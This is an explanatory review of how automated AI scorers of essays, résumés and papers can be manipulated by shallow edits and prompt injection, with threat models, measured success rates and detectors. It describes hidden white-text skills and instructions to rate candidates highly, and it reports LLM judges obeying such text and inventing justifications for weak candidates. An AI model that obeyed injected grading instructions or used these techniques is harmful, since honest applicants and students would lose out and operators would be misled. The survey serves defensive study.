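# Trivial manipulation of automated AI scoring: attacker cost, threat models and red-teaming

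## What a shallow edit is and what a threat model records

Automated scoring is the use of software to mark work that people submit. Testing companies use it on essays, employers on résumés, scientific conferences on research papers, and AI developers on the answers of their own models. Some of these scores change even when the work has not improved. For example, a student who pastes a second copy of an essay below the first has added nothing that a teacher would credit. *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (Walsh and Ivan, 2026) reports that Ravindran and Choi tried this on a scoring model built on a transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, and scores rose by an average of 0.93 on a scale from 1 to 6. When Walsh and Ivan made the same edit with their own scorer, which relies on a large language model (LLM), the average score instead fell from 3.11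 to 2.82 on a scale from 1 to 5.

A shallow edit is a simple change to submitted material that raises its AI score without raising its merit or giving the AI an instruction. Merit is the quality the score is supposed to measure, as competent human assessors would judge it. The definition excludes prompt injection, where the submitted text instructs the model, for example to award full marks.

### From file to decision

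Most AI scorers take a submission through five steps, and the submitter has full control of only the first.

| Step | What happens | What the submitter controls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| File | The submitter uploads a document or fills in a form | Everything: wording, length, layout, and content that no human reader will see |
| Extracted text | Software turns the file into plain text | Indirect influence, through the way the file is made |
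| Model input | The operator's software puts the text into a prompt beside the marking instructions, or computes features from it | The submitted text, but not the instructions around it |
| Score | The model returns a number or a preference | Nothing |
| Decision | The operator compares the score with a pass mark, or ranks the submissions | Nothing, unless the rules allow another try |

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, built a typical AI scoring system, a reviewer for research papers. A program converts each PDF into text with simple heading marks, removes page and line numbers, and appends the text to a prompt containing a conference's or journal's review rubric. With the conference rubric, the model returns a written review, scores from 1 to 4 for soundness, presentation and contribution, and an overall rating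 from 1 to 10. Li and colleagues also corrected every converted file by hand, a check that a busy screening system would probably skip. Without it, the string of characters the model receives may differ from the page a person sees, and can include words too small or too pale for anyone to notice.

### Trained scorers, LLM judges and their formats

How an input becomes a score depends on the kind of scorer. A trained scoring model learns from work that people have already marked. Early models counted features, such as vocabulary variety, and fed the counts into a simple formula. Later ones adjust a transformer until its outputs match the human marks. Both learn whatever goes along with high marks in the training set, and text length is the best-known example. Word choice can matter too. *GradingAttack* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Filighera and colleagues added adjectives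 and adverbs to wrong short answers. Graders based on BERT and T5, two earlier language models, accepted the altered answers, and human graders seldom noticed anything odd.

An LLM judge is a large language model that scores, compares or ranks material on the strength of a prompt. It needs no set of marked examples, which makes it cheap to set up. Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, write it as a function:

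R = P_θ(X_n, C)

Here X_n is the set of n items to judge, C is the context (instructions, criteria, perhaps some worked examples), θ is the model's parameters, and R is the result. The operator chooses C and θ, and a submitter supplies only one of the items in X_n. Some systems combine the two designs. In Walsh and Ivan's scorer, for example, an LLM looks for signs of skills such as collaboration, and a regression turns those signs into a mark. They built the system from 26,571 responses marked by trained human raters.

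With n = 1, the judge scores one item on its own (pointwise scoring). With n = 2, it chooses the better of two items (pairwise comparison). With larger n, it ranks the items. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) reprints a widely used pair of prompts from Zheng and colleagues. In the pointwise version, the judge must rate an answer from 1 to 10, considering its helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The answer appears below the question, after a marker that shows where it begins. In the pairwise version, the judge must consider the same qualities and choose the better of two answers.

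Under pointwise scoring, a submitter's edit only has to lift one item over a threshold, but under pairwise comparison the edited item has to beat a rival that may contain the same edit. Al Masoud and colleagues summarise a consistent result from Raina and colleagues, in whose experiment short phrases appended to a text inflated pointwise scores much more easily than they won comparisons. Raina and colleagues found those phrases by systematic search, so the result is only suggestive for manual edits.

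### The definition in two functions

Li and colleagues give the clearest formal account of what it means for a score to rise while the work stays the same. Let x be the original submission and x′ the edited one. Let f(x) be the AI score and V(x) the merit, which they take as the consensus of expert and responsible human reviewers. The scorer exists to approximate V. An edit leaves merit unchanged if

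|V(x′) − V(x)| ≤ ε

where ε is a tolerance for the noise in human judgement. Two careful reviewers often differ by a point on the same paper, so a change in V much smaller than that is one nobody could detect. The edit exploits the scorer if f(x′) is clearly higher than f(x) while this condition holds. Li and colleagues look for the x′ with the highest score they can find. A shallow edit asks for less, since any higher-scoring x′ will do.

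They add a second condition, that x′ should still pass for ordinary scientific writing, and express it in terms of perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text word by word. Shallow edits in general do not have to meet this condition. For example, anyone who opened a duplicated essay would notice the duplication, so that edit can only work where no person reads the essay.

The main weakness in the definition is the tolerance, ε. Noisier human judgement requires a larger ε, which allows more real improvement. V is also laborious to measure, because each item needs several competent judges. Li and colleagues instead control V by design, changing only the abstract, which is about 3.5% of a conference paper's text, and leaving the experiments and analysis alone.

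### Where honest improvement ends

Clear writing is part of merit in many settings that use AI scorers. A pointwise prompt in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) lists clarity alongside helpfulness, accuracy and completeness, and the conference rubric that Li and colleagues use includes a separate score for presentation. An author who untangles a muddled abstract, as any supervisor would advise, raises both f and V.

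Research on strategic classification, the study of how people adapt to a decision rule, calls the two cases gaming and improvement. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) defines gaming as a change that alters the classification but not the true label, and improvement as a change that alters both. A single action can be partly gaming and partly improvement. Classical models assume that the true label never changes, but *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) calls that assumption often too restrictive, because the steps people take to look better frequently make them better. For example, an edit might raise f, the AI score, by a full point and V, the score human assessors would give, by a fifth of a point. Most of the gain in the AI score would then be gaming, and the rest would be improvement.

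What counts as merit also depends on the test. Walsh and Ivan's scorer marks a situational judgement test, in which students say how they would handle a workplace or classroom conflict. Spelling, grammar and organisation are irrelevant there by design, so a spelling correction that raises the score is a shallow edit. The same correction would be an improvement in a language examination, which largely assesses those skills. Walsh and Ivan also found that adding a stock sentence in which the student promises to be respectful and non-confrontational raised the average score from 3.11 to 3.28, a very small effect. They class the sentence as meaningful content, but it looks closer to a shallow edit, since a student could memorise it and append it without having read the scenario.

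The abstract experiments have the same ambiguity, because Li and colleagues included improving clarity among their model's rewriting instructions. They give two reasons to think that clarity is not the main cause of the higher ratings. Scores for soundness and contribution rose more than scores for presentation, and the new abstracts were no more fluent as measured by perplexity. The first reason is stronger, because rewording an abstract cannot make an experiment sounder. Perplexity measures how predictable the wording is, and a less predictable sentence can be easier to follow.

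*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* acknowledges that the word "gaming" often carries a moral judgement, and cites an argument that people may have a legitimate claim to some control over the rules that classify them. An operator can measure how far f has moved away from V without settling that moral question.

### What a threat model records

A threat model describes who might attack a system, what they want, know and can do, and what resources an attack would take. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls for stated assumptions about the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The reason is as much scientific as practical, because nobody can refute the claim that a scorer resists manipulation until its maker specifies who the attackers are and what means they have. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on machine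 learning (NIST, 2025) classifies attacks by much the same criteria.

Those categories suit specialists who attack models. When the attacker is a student or a job applicant, the cost of trying and the risk of discovery decide a great deal, so a threat model for an AI scorer needs seven entries:

- Goal: the outcome the submitter wants, for instance a higher mark, a place above a rival, or just getting past a cut-off. NIST would file all of these under integrity violation, meaning that the system performs its task wrongly to the attacker's benefit.
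- Knowledge: what the submitter knows about the scorer. NIST's scale runs from white-box (full knowledge of the model and its training data) through grey-box to black-box (little or none). A student may know only that software does the marking.
- Access: what the submitter can touch. Al Masoud and colleagues separate attacks on a judge's training from attacks on its inputs after deployment. One of the training attacks they describe requires the attacker to poison 1% of the judge's training data, which is out of reach for someone who is applying for a job.
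- Skill: the expertise that the edit takes. Pasting a paragraph twice takes none, while a search that uses the model's gradients (the quantities that show how each input affects the output) takes training in machine learning.
- Effort: time and money for each submission. Li and colleagues put their abstract rewording at about five minutes and one dollar for a ten-page paper.
- Feedback: whether the submitter sees a score and can try again. Someone who gets a bare rejection after three months learns very little. Someone who can run a similar model at home can compare twenty versions in an evening and submit the best.
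- Penalty: what follows if someone notices. According to Li and colleagues, the computer-vision conference CVPR treats hidden prompts as an ethics violation that can lead to rejection without review, and sanctions at ICML, a machine-learning conference, can extend to an author's other submissions. A reworded abstract looks like normal editing, so there is little for such rules to catch.

Skill, access and effort can also be rated on a points scale, which makes it possible to compare manipulations as different as a padded essay and a doctored résumé.

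Vague entries make it hard to judge whether a defence is useful. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argues that researchers commonly justify their work with unrealistic attackers, and that robustness has no clear relation to security while the attacker's constraints are unknown. In one of its examples, a defence called ALP makes sense only if attackers of exactly the assumed type appear at least 7.1% of the time. For an AI scorer, the corresponding number is the share of submitters who make the edit. Every submitter can make it, but how many do has to be measured.

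### Score shift and decision flip

Submitters usually want a particular outcome, but most experiments measure changes in score. A score shift is the change in score that an edit causes, compared with repeated scoring of the unedited item. A decision flip is a score shift large enough to change the outcome, such as from reject to accept.

The comparison with repeated scoring matters because LLM judges can give the same answer different scores or verdicts. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two OpenAI models scored the same answers 50 times each. Scores for a given question had a standard deviation of about 0.60 on a ten-point scale. In pairwise comparison, an average of 13.6% of verdicts went against the majority verdict for the same pair. The study was small, with 29 tasks and one provider, and its answers averaged above 9 out of 10. That left scores little room to vary, so the noise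 may well be larger for middling work. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found instability in other models too. On a set of chatbot questions, the most consistent judge, Qwen 3, gave the same judgement three times in a row in only 61.3% of cases.

Suppose the pass mark is 6 and a submission has a true score of 5.4, the average the judge would give it over many runs. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, the pass mark is 1.2 standard deviations above the true score, and the chance of passing on a single scoring is about 12%. An edit that raises the score by 0.6 moves the average to 6 and the chance of passing to 50%. The same shift makes almost no difference to a submission with a true score of 3, which fails either way, and raises the chance for one with a true score of 7 from about 98% to 99.9%. The number of decisions an edit flips therefore depends on how many submissions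 have true scores just below the pass mark, as well as on the average shift.

Noise can also look like a successful edit. If the rules allow three independent tries, the unedited submission has about a 31% chance of passing at least once, and a submitter who changed a few words each time might credit the edits. Li and colleagues guard against this by collecting eight reviews of each paper before the edit and eight after. By their stricter measure, an attack succeeds only if the mean score rises and a statistical test shows that the rise is unlikely to be due to chance. A paper can meet this standard without crossing any acceptance threshold, because the measure tests only for a shift in score.

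Averaging several runs reduces noise but does not remove the shift caused by the edit. In the invented example, taking the mean of four scorings halves the standard deviation to 0.25. The unedited submission then passes less than 1% of the time, while the edited one still passes 50% of the time. Averaging therefore mostly removes the chance that an honest submission just below the line passes by luck. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) reports a compatible finding for real essays, where repeated scoring made a judge's marks more consistent but not more accurate.

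Sunkavalli's audit, a single-author preprint with a pre-registered plan, also shows how much an essay's distance from the pass mark depends on the model. Twelve LLM judges marked 977 Brazilian practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1000. They agreed with human marks to a similar degree (correlations between .47 and .56), yet the harshest and most lenient differed by 219 points on average. Relative to the scale, that is more than three times the shift in the invented example. The average also changed by up to 133 points between successive versions of a model. An edit too weak to flip a decision under one version could therefore flip it under the next, so a measured flip rate applies only to the model version and pass mark tested.

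## Résumé screening: hidden skills, job histories and instructions

Job applicants were hiding text in their résumés before language models read them. Many employers collect and sort applications with software called an applicant tracking system, which traditionally searched each résumé for keywords. Wirth (2026) recounts in *Trojan Horses in Recruiting* that some applicants responded by pasting the whole job description into the file in white text, which human readers don't notice. This is a form of keyword stuffing, which means loading a document with terms that a search rewards. Many employers now use an LLM to summarise, match or rank applications, and the same white text can hold an instruction to the model as easily as a list of skills.

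Until recently, the evidence that applicants hide text in their résumés was mostly anecdotal. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) reports the first large count. The paper uses "prompt injection" for all deliberately hidden text, including plain lists of skills. A list of skills contains no instruction, so "hidden data" is a better term for it, and adding one can be a shallow edit.

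### Two datasets and two detectors

The 196,682 résumés came from hireEZ, a recruitment-software company that took part in the research. One dataset holds 83,277 résumés from its applicant-matching product, sampled at about 5,000 a month from July 2024 to November 2025. The other holds 113,405 from several applicant tracking systems and covers July 2019 to December 2025.

Zhang and colleagues looked for text that software extracts from a PDF but that a reader cannot see on the page. An applicant can produce it by matching the text colour to the background, shrinking the type to about one point, placing words outside the page, or using a layer that PDF viewers do not display. The researchers built two detectors for such text:

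- The rule-based detector measures the size, contrast and visible ink of every piece of text. It passes anything suspicious to an LLM, which decides whether the text is an attempt to influence screening or an accident of formatting.
- The image-based detector turns each page into a picture. A model that reads both images and text then looks for words that appear in the extracted text but not in the picture.

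Both detectors returned a result for 62,029 résumés in the matching dataset, and the researchers checked a sample of each outcome by hand.

| Outcome | Résumés | Checked by hand | Confirmed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both detectors flagged the file | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Only the rule-based detector did | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Only the image-based detector did | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither did | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

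Flagged text counted as confirmed only if it was in the file, was practically invisible, and looked like a deliberate attempt to influence screening. The false alarms included decorative lettering, leftover watermarks, and visible text that the image-based detector wrongly flagged as hidden. The rule-based detector's flags were correct 86.1% of the time, compared with 92.7% for the image-based detector. Zhang and colleagues used the rule-based detector for the full count because it costs about a hundredth of a cent per file, while the image-based one costs 134 times as much.

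The detector flagged 2,030 résumés, 993 in the matching dataset (1.19%) and 1,037 in the tracking-system dataset (0.91%). Zhang and colleagues call the overall rate of 1% a conservative lower bound because the detector can miss hidden text, but it also raises false alarms. It flagged 793 files in the validation sample, and the hand checks imply that about 683 of these contained hidden text. Adding the 41 that only the image-based detector caught gives about 724. The flagged count is therefore a lower bound only if both detectors missed at least 70 more files, or about one in 900 of those they passed. A check of 100 files could easily fail to find any. If 86.1% of flags are correct in both datasets, about 1,750 of the flagged résumés contain hidden text, or 0.9% of all résumés. "About 1%" is a reasonable estimate, but the true figure could be somewhat lower.

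### Mostly data, seldom instructions

An LLM then sorted the flagged files by content. The hidden text was data with no instruction in 90.5% of the flagged files from the matching dataset and 95.7% of those from the tracking systems. Skills were the most common type of data, and the others were work experience, requirements copied word for word from a job posting, and degrees or certificates.

That leaves instructions in 9.5% and 4.3% of the flagged files, or about 94 and 45 résumés. Together they make up roughly one in 1,400 résumés in the whole collection. About 60% of them combined several techniques, such as telling the model to disregard its task and then dictating a favourable verdict. Another 28% or so contained only a request to be hired. Zhang and colleagues found no optimised attacks, which tend to produce text that makes no sense to a human reader.

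Several press accounts overstated the frequency of hidden instructions about fourteenfold. Duke University's announcement, *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026), said that at least 1% of the résumés contained hidden instructions, although it also mentioned invisible keywords. *1% of resumes contain hidden prompts to trick AI hiring tools* (Nordqvist, 2026) and Black Enterprise's *Job Seekers Use Hidden Resume Prompts To Outsmart AI Screeners* (2026) repeated the claim. The Russian technology site iXBT read the paper correctly. Its article, *В 1% резюме нашли скрытые prompt-инъекции* (2026), reported that more than 90% of the hidden text contained no direct command and concluded that a filter looking only for commands would miss this text.

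### A peak in 2024

In the tracking-system data, the share of flagged résumés stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from late 2019 to late 2023. It was about 1.2% in both halves of 2024, then fell to 0.67% by the second half of 2025. In the matching dataset, which begins in July 2024, the share also fell, from around 1.5% to about 1.0%.

The number of flagged résumés in the matching product still rose, because applications grew faster than the rate fell. Kingery puts the increase at sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025. If the rate fell by a third over those months, the volume of résumés must have grown about tenfold, so the sevenfold figure mostly reflects growth in hireEZ's traffic. Journal de l'Économie's *CV piégés* misreported this as a 700% rise in prevalence, which had fallen.

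Zhang and colleagues suggest that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise in 2024 and that fear of discovery caused the later fall, but they tested neither explanation. The publicity was largely about instructions, yet only about 45 of the 1,037 flagged tracking-system files contained any, so the rise probably consisted mostly of hidden data. Hidden skills and job histories also appear in the résumés from 2019, when applicants were trying to get past keyword searches and few employers used an LLM.

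### Why a hidden skill list can work

Suppose a job posting lists eight skills and the employer's software rejects anyone with fewer than six. An applicant has four of them and hides three more in white text.

1. The software extracts the text of the PDF. Plain text has no colour, so the white words come out looking the same as the black ones.
2. A parser, which may itself be an LLM, sorts the text into fields such as skills, employers and education. The skills field now holds seven of the eight skills.
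3. A matching program compares the field with the job requirements. Seven is more than six, so the application passes.
4. A ranking model or a recruiter sees the applicants who passed, including this one.

A hidden command is less likely than a hidden skill to survive parsing. It is not a skill, an employer or a degree, so the parser will probably drop it before it reaches a model that scores the résumé. If an LLM does read the full text, a command works only if the model follows it, whereas a hidden skill can count as evidence like any other skill listed. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is a likely reason applicants prefer hidden data to hidden commands, though habit could explain the preference just as well.

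The matching program would give the same credit for skills in black type, so the trick does not depend on hiding the list. White text mainly helps when the list is false or long enough to put a human reader off. An applicant who adds false skills in black type would get past both of Zhang and colleagues' detectors, which look for concealment and do not check whether a claim is true.

General prompt-injection detectors do badly on these files. Zhang and colleagues ran three of them on 10,000 résumés, of which 100 contained confirmed hidden text. PromptArmor found seven of the 100, and PromptGuard found five. DataSentinel found 87, but fewer than 1% of its flags were correct, which means it flagged about 9,700 of the 10,000 files. The low scores of PromptArmor and PromptGuard make sense because both look for commands, and only about one flagged file in ten contains one. A hidden list of programming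 languages reads the same as a visible one, so no detector that works from the text alone can tell them apart. The comparison does not show how much better the two new detectors are, because the 100 files with hidden text were ones that both had already flagged.

### How far hidden text moves a verdict

None of this shows that the tricks win interviews, because the hireEZ data contain no hiring outcomes and Zhang and colleagues deliberately avoided testing edits on live systems. The best evidence on effect sizes comes from laboratory experiments, the broadest by Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*. They asked LLMs to class the candidates in 150 pairs of LinkedIn profiles and job postings as no match, a potential match or a strong match. They then added hidden text of four types, each in four positions, and counted an attack as successful if the candidate moved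 up at least one class.

The table gives success rates averaged over the four positions. Two OpenAI models running with minimal reasoning have their own columns because they were much easier to manipulate than the other ten model configurations.

| Hidden content | Ten other configurations | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | GPT-5 Mini, minimal reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keywords from the job posting | 6.6–22.5% | 82.4% | 93.7% |
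| Invented job history | 16.6–46.2% | 99.6% | 97.1% |
| Instruction to rate the candidate highly | 8.1–39.0% | 82.6% | 92.3% |
| False notice that the job requirements have changed | 33.0–97.5% | 99.5% | 95.9% |

Keywords were the least effective content in ten of the twelve configurations, even though applicants hide skills more often than any other content. These results are compatible because the experiment leaves out the parsing and matching steps, where a skill list should help most. An LLM that reads a whole profile can detect that nothing in the job history supports the extra keywords. An invented job history does support them, which may be why it worked better.

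The lower success rates in the table are uncertain because Mu and colleagues compare the class after the edit with a baseline class, without measuring how often an unedited profile moves up when the model scores it again. Ordinary noise could account for a large part of the 7% success rate for keywords. The hidden text also differed from what a PDF extractor would deliver, because it included the formatting code that made it invisible and a label describing the keywords as hidden. These clues might lead a careful model to discount the keywords. The invented job histories, by contrast, may overstate the effect of false data, because they included a claim that the candidate met every requirement, which is closer to a verdict than to data.

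Merit is also hard to establish for résumés. Three people with experience of hiring for software and machine-learning jobs judged 61 of the pairs, and all three chose the same class for only 20, so the tolerance ε in the definition of a shallow edit is very wide here. Mu and colleagues partly avoid this problem by looking separately at the 19 candidates whom all three judged unsuitable. The models agreed with the humans on these candidates 94.7% of the time without hidden text, but promoted them in 42.2% of cases with it, averaged over all models and attacks. It is hard to argue that these promotions reflected real merit, though the group is small.

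The models disagreed more than the people did. On 463 unedited pairs, a DeepSeek model classed 80.3% of candidates as at least a potential match, while Gemini 2.5 Flash classed only 19.9% that way. For many applicants, the employer's choice of model will affect the outcome more than any hidden text.

Defences also made the model that Mu and colleagues tested accept fewer unedited profiles. A line in the prompt telling the model to reject cheats cut the success rate of hidden keywords from 16.3% to 7.9%, but hardly affected that of false changes to the job requirements (80.9% to 80.7%). It also lowered the acceptance rate for unedited profiles from 46.2% to 33.7%. When they also trained the model to recognise foreign instructions, the success rate of false job requirements fell to 41.1%, but the acceptance rate for unedited profiles fell to 26.8%.

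### One manipulator or many

Applicants compete with each other, so the value of an edit depends on how many others make it. Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, using pools of ten synthetic résumés for an IT support job. Two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o-mini, ranked each pool from best to worst. The researchers then added one of two sentences to a résumé. One praised the candidate as exceptionally well qualified, and the other told the model to place the candidate above everyone else. They call both prompt injection, but the praise contains no instruction and no new qualification, so it is a good example of a shallow edit.

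When all ten candidates had five years of experience and only one résumé contained the extra sentence, DeepSeek-V3.2 ranked that résumé an average of 4.2 places higher if the sentence was praise and 4.1 places higher if it was the instruction. With GPT-4o-mini, the average gain was 0.6 places for praise and 2.4 for the instruction.

Baxi and colleagues also mixed five candidates who had ten years of experience with five who had five years. With DeepSeek-V3.2, praise raised a less experienced candidate by an average of 3.0 places, and the instruction by 6.5. If the less experienced candidates normally rank sixth to tenth, or eighth on average, the instruction would move one of them to or near the top of the list. With GPT-4o-mini, praise had no effect on these candidates, and the instruction raised them by 2.6 places.

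The advantage shrank as more résumés in the pool contained the sentence. For DeepSeek-V3.2 and equally experienced candidates, it had almost disappeared when eight of the ten résumés included it. This is partly because ten people cannot all move up a list of ten, and a sentence in every résumé no longer distinguishes anyone. At the rate found in the hireEZ data, a pool of 100 applicants would contain about one with hidden text, so real manipulators are in the situation where Baxi and colleagues found the largest gains. Widespread use of the sentence also gives no protection under pointwise scoring, where each résumé only has to reach a pass mark.

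The experiment is best read as a demonstration of the mechanism, because it used one job, two models and two sentences, and measured quality only by years of experience.

### What reasoning changes

LLMs that write out intermediate steps before answering might be more likely to notice a planted instruction, and Mu and colleagues' results mostly support this. The average success rate of attacks on GPT-5 Mini fell from about 95% with minimal reasoning to about 20% with high reasoning. The thinking version of Qwen3 8B, a small open model, was also harder to manipulate than the ordinary version.

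Wirth examined how models justify their choice when the attack works. He gave two versions of Qwen 3 30B, one standard and one with reasoning, the CVs of three invented candidates for a data-science job in Mannheim. The weakest candidate had a business degree and had worked only as a supermarket cashier. Both versions chose the best candidate when the CVs were clean, but recommended the cashier when a hidden instruction to select him was added. The standard version's justification cited Python experience he did not have, which anyone could check against his CV. The reasoning version's justification was that, as a native German speaker, he would fit in best at the Mannheim office. This is harder to refute because it combines a fact with an opinion.

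Wirth then tried a more elaborate instruction, which told the model to present specific weaknesses as strengths. The model's standard version left out the least plausible claim, that the candidate's mediocre grade was a virtue. The reasoning version included it, but also wrote that one of his skills had been "reframed as" something grander, which would alert any attentive recruiter. Wirth's study is a qualitative case study of one model family and does not measure how often any of this happens. Together with Mu and colleagues' figures, it suggests that reasoning makes attacks less likely to succeed, and that recruiters may find successful attacks harder to spot if the instruction is simple.

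### Indeed's detector for instructions

The job-search company Indeed built a two-stage detector for the rarer problem of hidden instructions, described in *RAPIDS* (Augey, Levy and Akdemir, 2026). A small language model reads every résumé and passes suspicious ones to a larger LLM, which makes the final decision. The small model clears about 96.5% of honest résumés by itself, so the average check takes 115 milliseconds, and a million checks cost about $14 in fees for the larger model, compared with $389 if that model checked every résumé.

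Augey and colleagues used an LLM to expand 737 injections found in real résumés, and about 40 they wrote by hand, into 10,000 training examples for a small model, Sentinel-v2. Before this training, the model detected only 1.8% of the attacks in a test set of real résumés. Afterward it detected 88.7%, and the full system detected 98.2%. A blocklist of 35 phrases detected 36.9%, which suggests that many applicants copy the same few phrases.

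General detectors fail on résumés even when the résumés contain instructions. Augey and colleagues attribute some misses to length, saying that one short sentence makes little difference to how a model reads several pages of ordinary career history. Some requests are also ambiguous. For example, GPT-5 Mini did not flag one applicant's three-word plea to be hired, which could have been sincere.

The 98.2% is probably optimistic, because an LLM classifier first picked out the suspected attacks, so the test set may lack attacks that LLMs tend to miss. The rarity of attacks is a larger problem. Augey and colleagues estimate that at least 0.01% of résumés on Indeed contain an injection, which is lower than the 0.07% in the hireEZ data and much lower than 1%. On the real test set, the system wrongly flagged about 3 of 1,777 honest résumés. If that rate held in live traffic, a million résumés would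 include about 100 real attacks and produce about 1,700 false alarms. Three errors are too few for a precise estimate, and the honest résumés in the test may have looked more suspicious than most. Even so, it would be unfair to reject applicants automatically because of such a flag.

RAPIDS takes extracted text as input, so it cannot detect whether the words were visible on the page. It would process a list of skills written in white text the same way as any other list.

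### Do the tricks win interviews?

People Matters, a human-resources news site relaying Business Insider's reporting, quotes several recruiters' concerns about hidden text after the head of a captioning company found about 1,500 characters of white text in an application for a legal and compliance job. Nathalia Aryani, who directs human resources at a property-management company, pointed out that recruiters often read applications in batches and stop once they have enough good candidates. This makes the trick less effective if recruiters read applications in order of arrival, but it makes a high rank more valuable if they start at the top of a list ranked by software.

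Later human checks are a more general reason for doubt. According to Kingery, humans make all of hireEZ's final screening decisions, and an applicant with invented skills still has to get through an interview. But hidden text may only need to get the applicant to a human reader, and recruiters never see the applicants the filter has removed.

The evidence that the tricks do work in practice is just as weak. Neil Gong, one of the researchers on the hireEZ study, told Kingery that such attacks would have been completely effective a few years ago, but the study did not measure this. *CV piégés* describes an applicant who got one interview from sixty applications, and then six from thirty after adding hidden instructions. The story is unverified, and the applicant may also have changed other things, such as which jobs they applied for. A convincing test would require sending matched résumés,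 with and without hidden text, to real employers, which raises ethical problems.

### The threat model for résumé screening

The people who hide text are hard to profile. In the hireEZ data, technology workers submitted the most flagged résumés, but only because so many of them apply, and their rate is close to the average. Entry-level and executive candidates have somewhat higher rates than managers. The table below has separate columns for hidden data and hidden instructions because they require different knowledge from the applicant and are likely to fail in different ways. The entries for effort are estimates, since none of the studies timed an applicant.

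| Entry | Hidden skills or job history | Hidden instruction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal | Pass a keyword filter or rank higher | Get a favourable verdict from an LLM |
| Knowledge | That software screens résumés; the job posting supplies the keywords | That an LLM reads the text, but not which model or prompt |
| Access | The applicant's own file | The applicant's own file |
| Skill | Basic word processing | Basic word processing and a phrase from an online tutorial |
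| Effort | A few minutes for each job, and no money | A few minutes once, then none, because the text is reusable |
| Feedback | An invitation, a rejection or silence; tests at home use a different system | The same |
| Penalty | Possible rejection if someone finds the text; awkward questions at interview if the skills are false | Possible rejection if someone finds the text |

The penalty for being caught is the least certain factor for the attacker. HireEZ has added both of Zhang and colleagues' detectors to its products, so discovery is becoming more likely, but each employer decides what to do about it. Tianlong Chen, another of the researchers, told Kingery that some applicants may have used templates without knowing they contained hidden text. An employer who rejects every flagged résumé would punish these applicants too.

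## Student essays: padding, repetition and notes to the grader

Software began marking student essays in the 1960s. Ellis Page, who developed the first system, distinguished the quality an examiner cares about, now called the "construct", from a countable stand-in for it, now called the "proxy". His computer could not judge whether a word suited its sentence, but it could count the words missing from a list of common ones, and Page expected students with better diction to use more of these. Perelman (2020) argues in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* that most scoring engines were still adding up weighted proxies half a century later.

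### Why length and long words raised scores

The best-documented engine is e-rater, which belongs to the Educational Testing Service (ETS), the organisation behind the GRE admission test for graduate schools. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, list twelve features in its 2016 version, including grammar errors, sentence variety, vocabulary and organisation. A linear regression combines them:

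score = b₀ + b₁c₁ + b₂c₂ + … + b₁₂c₁₂

Each c is the value of one feature. ETS fits the weights, b, so that the total comes as close as possible to the marks human raters gave a large set of essays. A student who raises any feature with a positive weight raises the score, whether or not the essay is better. Some of the features are easy to raise:

| Quality | What e-rater calculates | Cheap way to raise it |
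| --- | --- | --- |
| Organisation and development | The number of paragraph-like units and their average length | Write more, in more paragraphs |
| Vocabulary | How rare the words are | Memorise a list of rare words |
| Lexical complexity | The average number of characters in a word | Replace short words with long ones |

Length was a sensible proxy for quality when students did not know about it, because people who write well under time pressure usually write more. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.71 between human scores and word count in one collection of essays, ASAP 2.0. A regression fitted to scores like these will give weight to length, or to something that grows with it. Perelman retells an anecdote from Mark Shermis, a supporter of automated scoring, who put the 271-word Gettysburg Address through several early engines and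 got only 2s and 3s.

### Nonsense essays with top marks

In 2014 Perelman, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and three undergraduates built a program called BABEL to show how little the engines' scores depended on meaning. The user enters one to three keywords, and BABEL writes an essay of long, rare words in mostly grammatical sentences that make no sense. The team built it in four weekly meetings, and all four scoring engines they could access gave its essays high marks. Education Week (2014) reported that one essay scored 5.4 out of 6, which placed it in the 90th percentile.

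Perelman tested e-rater through a paid practice website for GRE candidates. The site accepted up to 1,000 words, so he padded his submissions by generating two essays from the same keywords and shuffling their paragraphs together. He submitted 19 pairs of essays. All 38 essays scored at least 4 out of 6, and 16 scored 6. Of those 16, 14 were between 950 and 999 words long. This is consistent with what is known about e-rater's features, but we would need to compare the lengths of the other 22 essays to tell how much the extra words helped.

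Cahill and colleagues at ETS then repeated the test on a much larger scale, generating 106,239 BABEL essays on 100 exam questions. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or a 5. The 2016 version was somewhat stricter, but its scores were still far higher than the essays deserved. Cahill and colleagues attribute this to regression, which uses the value of each feature without checking whether it is plausible. The BABEL essays' vocabulary values did not overlap at all with those of real candidates' essays. A human examiner would be suspicious of such values, but the formula multiplied them by their weight.

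A BABEL essay has no original to improve, so it isn't a shallow edit, and both Perelman and ETS accept that no candidate could run the program in an exam. They disagree about whether students could use its techniques themselves. ETS researchers had tried one of these by replacing up to 5% of the words in real GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms, and between 80% and 90% of the scores did not change. Perelman objects that 5% is only ten words in a 200-word essay. But ten well-placed synonyms is probably about what a candidate can manage from memory, so the ETS experiment is a fair test of that technique.

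In an earlier ETS study by Powers and colleagues, experts on writing and language software wrote essays meant to mislead e-rater. They found it easier to get a score that was too high than one that was too low. At the time, they could get too high a score just by repeating the same paragraphs over and over, which requires no word list.

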